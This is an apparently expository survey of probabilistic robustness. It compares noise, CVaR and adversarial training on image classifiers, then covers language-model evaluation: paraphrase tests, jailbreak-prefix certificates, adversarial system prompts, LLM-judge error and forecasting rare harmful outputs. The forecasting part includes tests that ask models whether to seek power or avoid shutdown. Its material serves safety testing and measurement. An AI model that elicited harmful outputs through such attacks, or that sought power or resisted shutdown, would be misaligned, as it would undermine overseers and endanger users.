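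| Dataset | Standard | Uniform noise | CVaR | PGD | KL-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.2% | 89.4% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.5% | 64.6% | 60.7% | 55.9% | 62.3% |
| CINIC-10 | 36.2% | 78.8% | 69.0% | 67.0% | 74.1% |
| SVHN | 91.0% | 93.5% | 91.7% | 88.1% | 90.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 56.0% | 58.3% | 54.9% | 48.9% | 55.3% |
| ImageNet-50 | 76.9% | 76.8% | 73.3% | 62.9% | 69.0% |

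On all six datasets, noise training is first or nearly tied for first, and PGD training is behind CVaR training. Even PGD training beats standard training on CINIC-10 and CIFAR-100. MNIST is an exception to the pattern because adversarial training barely lowers clean accuracy there. On a small network, PGD training reaches 98.3% and uniform noise training reaches 97.8%.

### What the denominator does not explain

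With all images counted, the two experiments give nearly the same score for PGD training (82.3% and 82.2%) but different scores for the other methods. Noise training scores ten points higher in PRBench than in the 2022 experiment. The 2022 result is odder, because the noise-trained network was no more accurate than the standard network under the kind of noise it had trained on. If the PRBench result is right, plain noise training does about as well as CVaR training did in 2022, and the 2022 comparison had a weak baseline.

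PRBench's CVaR-trained network has 89.91% clean accuracy, about four points less than the original. When Bungert and colleagues used this method, clean accuracy depended strongly on the tail mass ρ, so a different ρ could explain the gap. Robey and colleagues describe their method as needing considerably less computation than adversarial training, but in PRBench, with 20 random draws per image, it took twice as long as PGD training.

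Weak attacks overstate the robustness of PRBench's CVaR network. Its accuracy is 41.79% under PGD with 10 steps and 33.45% with 20, but 0.0% under AutoAttack and 0.0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the gap between the network's raw scores instead of cross-entropy. Judged only by 10-step PGD, the network would look nearly as robust as the PGD-trained one, which has 50.86% accuracy on that test. Croce and Hein found that PGD can fail when cross-entropy gives it no usable slope, which probably explains these results.

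### Larger perturbations

The ranking changes when the noise is stronger than the perturbations used in training. The next table shows accuracy under uniform noise for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, again multiplied by clean accuracy so that all images count. PGD training used a radius of 8/255, or about 0.03, and the noise radius in the last column is nearly four times that.

| Training | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.08 | Radius 0.10 | Radius 0.12 |
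|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| CVaR | 88.7% | 78.9% | 70.7% | 61.4% |
| PGD | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| KL-PGD | 87.2% | 85.7% | 84.5% | 82.9% |

PGD training loses 4 points as the radius grows from 0.03 to 0.12, while standard training loses 48. KL-PGD matches uniform-noise training at 0.08 and far exceeds it at 0.12. Adversarial training therefore has an advantage here that does not depend on the denominator.

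Still, the network trained on Gaussian noise beats KL-PGD at 0.08 and 0.10 and matches PGD training at 0.12. At the same nominal radius, Gaussian noise damages a standard network more than uniform noise does, so this network probably trained on stronger perturbations. Someone who expects noise of radius 0.12 could also train a network on noise of that size, which would be a fairer comparison with the adversarially trained ones.

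The ranking also depends on the architecture. PRBench includes ViT-Large, a 307-million-parameter network pretrained on other images. At radius 0.12 on CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives 86.7% for standard training, 89.1% for uniform noise and 85.6% for PGD training. For this network, PGD training doesn't overtake standard training even at the largest radius tested. But under AutoAttack, the PGD-trained version has 43.05% accuracy, while the standard and noise-trained versions both have 0.0%.

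### Methods that aim at both

AT-PR was supposed to improve probabilistic robustness directly, but on ResNet-18 its published ProbAcc(0.01) is only 0.23 points higher than that of PGD training. Each score is based on about 8,500 images, so chance alone could produce a difference that small. AT-PR improves clean accuracy more clearly, by 2.5 points. On all three convolutional networks tested on CIFAR-10, KL-PGD is more accurate than AT-PR both on clean images and under AutoAttack, and it takes about a sixth of the time. AT-PR's search for the widest region of errors therefore doesn't seem to be worth the extra time in these experiments.

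*Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, published in September 2026 by Zhang and colleagues, introduces a newer method, PAT. The paper has two authors in common with PRBench but a different lead author. PAT samples perturbations with a noisy search that favors high losses close to the original image, then gives the most damaging perturbations less weight in training.

Zhang and colleagues derive PAT from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, which they write in terms of the relative entropy between two distributions. Substituting their definitions cancels most of the terms and leaves

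$$p\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}[\ell]}{\ell_{\min}}$$

where p is the local failure probability and ℓ_min is the smallest loss of any error. This is Markov's inequality. With ℓ_min held fixed, as in their derivation, improving the bound just means lowering the mean loss under random noise, which is what noise training does.

The practical algorithm is much closer to adversarial training. It weights each perturbation by e^(−βℓ), where ℓ is the loss. With the example value β = 0.001, a perturbation with a loss of 10 gets 99.2% of the weight of one with a loss of 2.

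On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, PAT has the highest published robustness to noise at every scale tested. At scale 0.2, it scores 80.62%, compared with 78.22% for AT-PR and 77.03% for PGD training. But under a PGD attack, it is less accurate than PGD training, at 32.53% compared with 45.80%. At scale 0.1, PAT's robustness score of 95.53% exceeds its clean accuracy of 82.44%, so these scores apparently leave out misclassified images, as PRBench's do.

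Multiplying by clean accuracy changes the order at the smaller scale. Clean logit pairing, which trains on original images and penalizes differences between the network's outputs for original and attacked images, then leads PAT 79.4% to 78.8% at scale 0.1. PAT leads 66.5% to 65.6% at scale 0.2. The same switch occurs in all four combinations of dataset and architecture in the paper's main comparison. That comparison includes no network trained on random noise, so it doesn't show whether PAT improves on that method, which takes the least compute.

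## How can robustness be defined when inputs are text and outputs are sampled?

To test an image classifier, a researcher adds noise to a photograph, runs the network once and compares its answer with a label. This procedure doesn't carry over to a language model, which continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Words can't be changed by a small numeric amount, as a pixel's brightness can be changed by 8/255, and replacing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can get a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. Many different answers may be acceptable, so a person or another program also has to judge which outputs are failures.

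### Neighborhoods made of words

Synonym replacement gives the simplest perturbation neighborhood for text. Suppose a prompt has 20 replaceable words with 10 synonyms each. Each position then has 11 options, including the original word, so the neighborhood contains 11²⁰, or about 7 × 10²⁰, versions of the prompt. A uniform draw keeps each original word with probability 1/11, so it typically changes about 18 of the 20 words. Only 19,201 versions change two words or fewer, and the chance of drawing one of them is about 3 in 10¹⁷.

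A tester could instead replace each word with probability 10%, which changes two words on average. This rule can produce the same versions as uniform sampling, but it makes heavily changed ones much less likely. If a model fails whenever more than ten words differ from the original, its local failure probability is above 99.999% under uniform sampling and about 7 in 10 million under this rule.

Synonyms are also rarely exact. If 1% of replacements change what the prompt asks for, then 17% of uniform draws and 2% of the gentler draws contain at least one such change. A tester who scores every version against the original prompt's correct answer could therefore fail a perfect model at ρ = 1% under either rule.

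Perturbing embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model first converts its tokens, avoids the need to choose words. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes such perturbations among its tests. An embedding has a ball around it, but most points in the ball correspond to no word, so no user could type them.

Many tests use another language model to paraphrase the prompt. The sampling distribution is then that model's output distribution, which nobody can write as a formula, so testers check the paraphrases instead. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires all versions of a prompt to keep the same task, answer format and scoring, so that every version measures the same thing.

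*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gives an example of such a check. It studies how models decide in dilemmas such as whether to move a dog or a watercolor out of the rain first. Two judges rated each paraphrase for meaning, task constraints, natural English and a real change of wording, and a single objection excluded it. On 262 prompts, the accepted paraphrases caused no statistically reliable change in four models' choices. A manual check of 50 paraphrases found none that altered the meaning. By the exact binomial limit, up to 5.8% of paraphrases could still alter it, so a test at ρ = 1% would need a much larger check.

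### Two sources of chance

A failure can come from the wording of the prompt or from the random choice of tokens. Write x′ for a paraphrase drawn from the sampling distribution r, and o for an output that the model samples in response. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled output shows a given behavior. If the behavior is a failure, this is

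$$e(x')=\Pr_{o}\big[\,o\text{ is a failure}\mid x'\,\big]$$

The joint definition of robustness limits the chance of a failure when both the paraphrase and the output are random:

$$p_{\text{joint}}=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim r}\big[e(x')\big]$$

The nested definition first decides whether each paraphrase is acceptable, by comparing its elicitation probability with a limit τ. The model passes if at most a fraction ρ of paraphrases exceed the limit:

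$$\Pr_{x'\sim r}\big[e(x')>\tau\big]\le\rho$$

The quantile definition leaves τ open and reports the lowest limit the model would meet:

$$Q_\rho=\inf\big\{u:\ \Pr_{x'\sim r}[e(x')>u]\le\rho\big\}$$

Suppose model A fails on 1% of its outputs for every paraphrase, while model B fails on every output for 1% of paraphrases and never fails on the others.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
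| Joint failure probability | 1% | 1% |
| Share of paraphrases with e above τ = 0.5% | 100% | 1% |
| Share of paraphrases with e above τ = 5% | 0% | 1% |
| Quantile of e at ρ = 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Quantile of e at ρ = 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| Chance of a failure in 100 outputs for one random paraphrase | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of a failure in one output for each of 100 random paraphrases | 63% | 63% |

B passes the nested test and A fails it when ρ = 2% and τ = 0.5%, but the results reverse when ρ = 0.5% and τ = 5%. A user who gets a bad answer from A can ask again in the same words, with a 99% chance of success, while a user of B has to rephrase the question. An attacker has to search for one of B's bad wordings, but that wording then causes a failure every time.

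The best way to divide a fixed number of outputs among paraphrases depends on the definition of robustness. Drawing one output for each of 10,000 paraphrases estimates the joint probability with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points for either model. Drawing 100 outputs for each of 100 paraphrases gives the same precision for A, but the standard error for B rises to 1 percentage point because the test covers only 100 wordings. Drawing one output per paraphrase is therefore safer for estimating the joint probability, but, like testing a single perturbation per image, it can't distinguish A from B.

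The variance of the results splits the same way. If each output counts as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the total variance for one prompt is the variance of e across paraphrases plus the average of e(1 − e). All of A's variance is in the second term, and all of B's is in the first. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses a version of this split with a third term for differences in difficulty between test questions.

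Some tests remove the randomness of the outputs with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so any disagreement between answers must come from the wording of the inputs. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) uses this setup and defines paraphrase consistency as the share of k paraphrases that receive the most common answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every paraphrase therefore scores 100%.

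Greedy decoding can also hide failures. Suppose a model refuses a request 60% of the time and leaks information it should withhold 40% of the time, and the first token determines which happens. Greedy decoding would always produce a refusal, but ten sampled outputs would include at least one leak 99.4% of the time. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) found that greedy evaluations wrongly indicated success for both alignment and unlearning, the removal of specified knowledge from a model. They propose metrics with high-probability guarantees about the whole output distribution.

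### What paraphrase tests have found

Paraphrasing often changes individual answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) used sets of checked paraphrases and found that the answers to up to 23% of questions changed between correct and incorrect, and that up to 47% of the sets contained conflicting answers. The second figure can be higher because two conflicting answers may both be wrong.

*PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models misuse stored memories about a user, gives a more reassuring result. It compared failure rates on 50 original samples and their paraphrases. The rate at which memories leaked into unrelated subjects went from 36% to 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 70% to 64% for Llama 4 Maverick and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. The rate of sycophancy, meaning undue agreement with the user, stayed at 52% for GPT-5.2 and 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. *PersistBench* concludes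 that the failures do not depend on brittle surface cues.

The results support that conclusion for the overall rates, but they don't show how stable the models are on each sample. A change from 36% to 34% means that 18 of the 50 samples failed before paraphrasing and 17 failed after. The outcome could have changed for anywhere from 1 to 35 samples, depending on how many failed both times, so the two papers are compatible.

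Some changes in output would happen without any paraphrasing. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10–34% of the variance in its results to repeated sampling from the same model and prompt. It warns that researchers who sample only one output per prompt may mistake this noise for an effect of the prompt. *Compared to What?* (2026) uses paraphrases as a baseline for tests that change one detail of a prompt, such as a person's gender. If paraphrasing changes the answers just as much, the tester has little reason to attribute the change to that detail.

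*Hallucination-R1* (2026) counts how many questions fail on one paraphrase and how many fail on at least one of five. The second count is a worst case over a small random sample, so it depends on the number of paraphrases and on how much the failures concentrate on the same questions. With a 10% average failure rate, 41% of questions would fail on at least one of five paraphrases if the failures were independent, but only 10% would if the same questions always failed.

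A quantile over prompts can also hide this clustering if scores are first averaged over questions. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) estimates the distribution of a model's benchmark score, including its quantiles, over more than 100 prompt templates, which shows how much the score depends on the choice of template. But suppose that each of 100 templates makes the model fail on a different 1% of the questions. Every template then gives a score of 99% and all the quantiles are equal, even though the model fails each question under exactly one template.

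### Testing whether the outputs change

Sometimes a tester has no definition of failure and wants to know only whether a change to the prompt affects the answers. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, treat this as a hypothesis test. They sample k outputs for the original prompt and k for the changed one, then use embeddings to compute two sets of similarities. The first set is between pairs of original outputs and shows how much the answers vary by chance. The second is between each original output and each output for the changed prompt. The effect size is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets, which is zero if they have the same distribution.

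With finite samples, this divergence is above zero even when the change has no effect. Rauba and colleagues therefore repeatedly shuffle all 2k outputs into two random groups and recompute the divergence each time. The p-value is approximately the share of shuffles that give a divergence at least as large as the original. Shuffling reuses the existing outputs, so it needs no further calls to the model.

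In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues put an instruction to act as a certain persona before a medical question. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed no significant change for any of four medical personas, such as a doctor or a nurse. For four other personas, including a comedian and a child, the change was significant in five of the eight combinations of model and persona. Rauba and colleagues report that smaller models lack this pattern and suggest that those models are less robust.

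The paper's table doesn't fully support this. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller models, had no significant change for the medical personas and significant changes for three of the other four, exactly like GPT-3.5. Two other small models had no significant change for any persona. Of the table's 72 tests, 18 are significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce three or four. At most two of the 18 remain significant after applying the Bonferroni correction, which the paper recommends for multiple tests, to the whole table.

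The test can also miss some changes in the output distribution. Suppose a model recommends drugs in half of its original outputs and surgery in the other half, and a changed prompt makes it always recommend drugs. Two original outputs agree half the time, and so do an original and a new output. The two sets of similarities therefore have the same distribution, and the test will probably miss the change. Rare failures are also hard to detect. If a new wording causes a failure in 1% of outputs, a sample of 20 outputs will contain no failures 82% of the time.

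A model could pass any test of this kind by ignoring the prompt. In a second experiment, Rauba and colleagues therefore include changes that should alter the answer, such as a cholesterol value that moves a patient into another risk group. They compare how often the test detects these changes with how often it detects irrelevant ones, such as a different patient name. Phi-3 did best when the allowed rate of false detections was 1%, and Mistral-7B did best at 5%. The results were generally sensitive to the embedding model, so an auditor should probably try several.

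*ProTIP* (2024) applies probabilistic robustness to text-to-image models, which generate images from a written description. As Zhao explains, the method randomly changes characters in the description and compares a set of images generated from the original text with a set generated from the changed text. A changed description counts as an adversarial example if the two sets differ under a statistical test. To save computation, the method stops comparing images once the result is clear and uses an adaptive confidence bound to determine how many changed descriptions it needs. *ProTIP* also used the probabilistic robustness score to rank defenses on 36 prompts.

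This is a nested definition in which a statistical test replaces the limit τ, so the test's errors count as failures of the model. If the test wrongly reports a difference in 5% of comparisons, a model unaffected by typing errors would get a failure probability of 5%. Generating more images does not necessarily help, because a test for any difference between two distributions will then detect smaller differences, including ones that no viewer would notice.

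### Certificates over prompts

Chaudhary and colleagues take prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention and add a random prefix. They draw the prefixes from random strings of tokens and from variations on known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). They then bound the probability of biased responses for that distribution of prefixes. This bound, called a certificate, holds with high confidence but is not a proof.

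*Lumos* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the tester draws independent prompts, counts the acceptable responses and computes an exact binomial interval. With one response per prompt, this certifies the joint measure, so models A and B would be equally likely to pass.

The interval is less useful for proving that a model can do harm. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when none of the sampled outputs is harmful, the lower limit on the probability of harm is zero, whether harmful outputs are impossible or just too rare to appear in the sample.

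A verifier can avoid sampling the outputs because a language model provides the probability of every possible next token. As in branch and bound, each known bad output raises the lower bound on e by its probability, and each known good output reduces the upper bound by its probability. *BEAVER* (2025) is a nested method that computes guaranteed bounds for each prompt, then samples prompts to estimate the share that are risky.

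*BEAVER* was tested on requests combined with adversarial system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. At 95% confidence, at least 42% of the privacy prompts were risky for each of five models. For toxic outputs, the share was at least 83–90%, depending on the model, for Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.3-70B, at least 26% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and at least 14% for Qwen3-4B. The first three models therefore have serious problems on this distribution, but the last two may not be much safer, because these figures are lower limits.

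Testing can also happen while a system is running. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025), by Levy and colleagues, adapts a sampling method called RoMA from CIFAR-10 classifiers to language models. RoMA examines how a network's confidence scores vary under random perturbations to estimate how close the network comes to an error. The paper checks such estimates against exact counts on networks small enough to allow them. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) describes the approach as a way to get robustness estimates where deterministic guarantees cannot be obtained.

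Confidence scores carry more information than a count of errors, but using them to estimate the probability of a rare failure requires an assumption about the tail of their distribution. Suppose an error occurs when a score moves 5 standard deviations from its mean. If the scores are normally distributed, the failure probability is about 3 in 10 million. If they follow a logistic distribution, which has a similar shape near the center, it is about 1 in 9,000. A sample of a few hundred perturbations could easily be too small to distinguish the two distributions.

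### When the judge is wrong

Most of these methods assume that someone can recognize a failure. In practice, testers often use another language model as the judge, and its mistakes enter the result. Let θ be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the judge catches, and f the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. The judged failure rate m is then

$$m=s\,\theta+f\,(1-\theta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

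The second formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a correction from 1978 that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language-model judges.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that false alarms dominate when failures are rare. If the true failure rate θ is 0.1%, and the judge catches s = 90% of failures but wrongly flags f = 1% of good outputs, the judged rate is 1.09%, almost 11 times the true rate. The correction is exact if s and f are known, but testers have to estimate them from human-labeled outputs. With 1,000 labeled good outputs, the standard error of f is 0.3 percentage points, three times the true failure rate.

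Judge errors distort worst-case scores even more. If a judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each good output, a perfect model has a 63% chance of at least one apparent failure in 100 outputs. A nested test with τ = 5% would tolerate these scattered errors, but not a judge that consistently misreads the answers to certain paraphrases.

A judge can also miss most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge of customer-transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the known problem patterns, and argues that a reported failure rate of 0% from such a judge can't bound the true rate without independent human data. Even if the tester knew that the judge flagged 20% of failures (s = 20%), 299 unflagged outputs would limit the true failure rate only to 5%, compared with 1% for a perfect judge. A weak judge's figures can be corrected, but *Bias and Uncertainty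 in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when s − f is small. If the same judge also wrongly flagged 5% of acceptable outputs (f = 5%), the correction would multiply any error in the judged rate by almost seven.

Measuring a judge's accuracy once is not enough either. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) proves error bounds for judges, but each bound applies only to one generating model, decoding method, system prompt and distribution of prompts. Changing any of these requires recalculating the bound on labeled data. Robustness tests often change the distribution of prompts deliberately, so a judge whose accuracy was measured on ordinary prompts may be less accurate on the perturbed ones.

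### Outputs too rare to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study the language-model equivalent of a very small local failure probability. They remove the random outputs by using greedy decoding, and they remove the judge by defining the event as the model outputting one particular token in response to a random prompt. Each prompt consists of tokens drawn independently from a specified distribution, such as tokens that occur in Python code or in Spanish text.

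Wu and Hilton tested three small models, with one, two and four layers, on eight such distributions. For each model and distribution, they ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts to estimate the true probabilities, then chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could call the model only 65,536 times, so random sampling would usually miss any given token. The reference probabilities are themselves rough for the rarest tokens, since a one-in-a-billion token would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.

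Two methods use importance sampling to estimate the probability that a model outputs a rare target token. They draw prompts from a distribution q that makes the target more likely, then correct for this by weighting each prompt by p(x)/q(x), its original probability divided by its new one. Suppose the target has a probability of one in a million, and q makes every prompt that produces it 500,000 times as likely. About half the draws then produce the target, each with a weight of 1/500,000, so the estimate is still about one in a million. One method reweights each token position separately, using the gradient of the target token's score. The other uses a Metropolis–Hastings random walk over whole prompts, so it can account for interactions between tokens.

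The other two methods don't need to find a prompt that produces the target token. The better one, quadratic logit decomposition, records the network's internal activations just before the output and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

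The recombination treats uncorrelated parts as independent, which they may not be. If two parts each take an extreme value on one prompt in 10,000, independence implies that both do so on one prompt in 100 million. But the true probability is zero if the two extremes never occur together.

Both importance sampling methods did better than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than a simple method that fits a normal distribution to the target token's score. The simple method barely improved on guessing the same constant for every token. The importance sampling method that treats token positions separately worked best on smaller models, and the one that uses a random walk worked best on larger ones.

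Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that avoid a search, because a search can be infeasible even when the probability is easy to estimate. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function whose outputs look random. Finding a prompt that produces a given output is infeasible, but treating the outputs as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability.

The ranking depends partly on the loss used to score the estimates. Wu and Hilton use a/b − ln(a/b) − 1, where a is the true probability and b is the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so they first adjust each method's outputs with a formula fitted to known probabilities. A tester would not have those probabilities in practice.

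Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace this loss with a family of losses that stay finite at zero and have an adjustable penalty for underestimates. They also apply multilevel splitting, which Webb and colleagues used on images, to language models. Their method moves activations toward a failure instead of perturbed prompts, and it can follow gradients because activations are continuous. It assumes that activations follow a distribution fitted to typical ones, and the estimate is biased if that distribution is wrong.

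When over- and underestimates count about equally, their method beats quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly ties with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates count much more, quadratic logit decomposition can do better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the method that tends to overestimate may be better for a cautious safety audit. Both papers study single tokens from very small models, while most testers are concerned with long outputs and large systems.

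### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Jones and colleagues worked with much larger models and more realistic behaviors, but they extrapolate from a sample instead of searching for the rare event. A developer might test 1,000 queries before release and want to know what will happen with 100,000 from the same distribution. The queries here are different requests, not paraphrases of one prompt, but the definitions are the same. Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

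- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries gets one output. Averaged over random queries, it equals 1 − (1 − p_joint)ⁿ.
- Behavior frequency is the share of queries with an elicitation probability above τ, as in the nested definition.
- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The forecast for it is the quantile at ρ = 1/n.

The risk of at least one failure across many queries can be high even when the risk from the worst single query is tiny. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

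The forecasts rely on a pattern from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in random samples. If the highest elicitation probabilities follow it, then −ln Q falls by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold, where Q is the quantile at ρ = 1/n. In this made-up example, the factor is 2/3:

| Top share of queries | −ln Q | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
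| 1% | 13.8 | 1 in a million | measured |
| 0.1% | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 0.01% | 6.1 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 0.001% | 4.1 | 1.7% | forecast |

Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set. This excludes typical queries, which may carry little information about the tail, but it also makes the forecast sensitive to which few extreme queries happened to be sampled.

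Their main experiment used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they had a language model write 100,000 queries, and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. Most results use the probability of one specific harmful answer. A single run of the model gives this probability exactly, with no judge, but the probability understates the risk because it leaves out every other way to phrase the same instructions.

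The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries. A reported 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders on average. For behavior frequency, the average error was about 0.8 orders, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the log-normal method.

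The forecasts were too low only 34% of the time. Jones and colleagues compare this with the 50% expected of an unbiased method, but the quantile forecasts are probably more biased than that comparison suggests. The highest of n random values exceeds the true quantile at ρ = 1/n about 63% of the time, so a perfect forecast of the quantile would be too low that often. For a safety test, a forecast that is too high is better than one that is too low.

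Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test closer to actual use, with 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 outputs per query and counted an output as harmful if it contained a keyword specific to the substance. The average error in worst-query risk was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. Keyword matching is a crude test, since an output can contain the keyword without giving usable instructions.

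In another experiment, they varied the system prompt and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about whether to seek power or avoid being shut down. The average absolute error in worst-query risk was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. They caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations.

All of these forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and none extends beyond about three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extrapolate further, to the billions of queries that deployed models receive, but they could not run enough queries to check. They also did not test attackers who adapt their queries to the model's answers, which changes the distribution and could make a forecast from earlier queries far too low.
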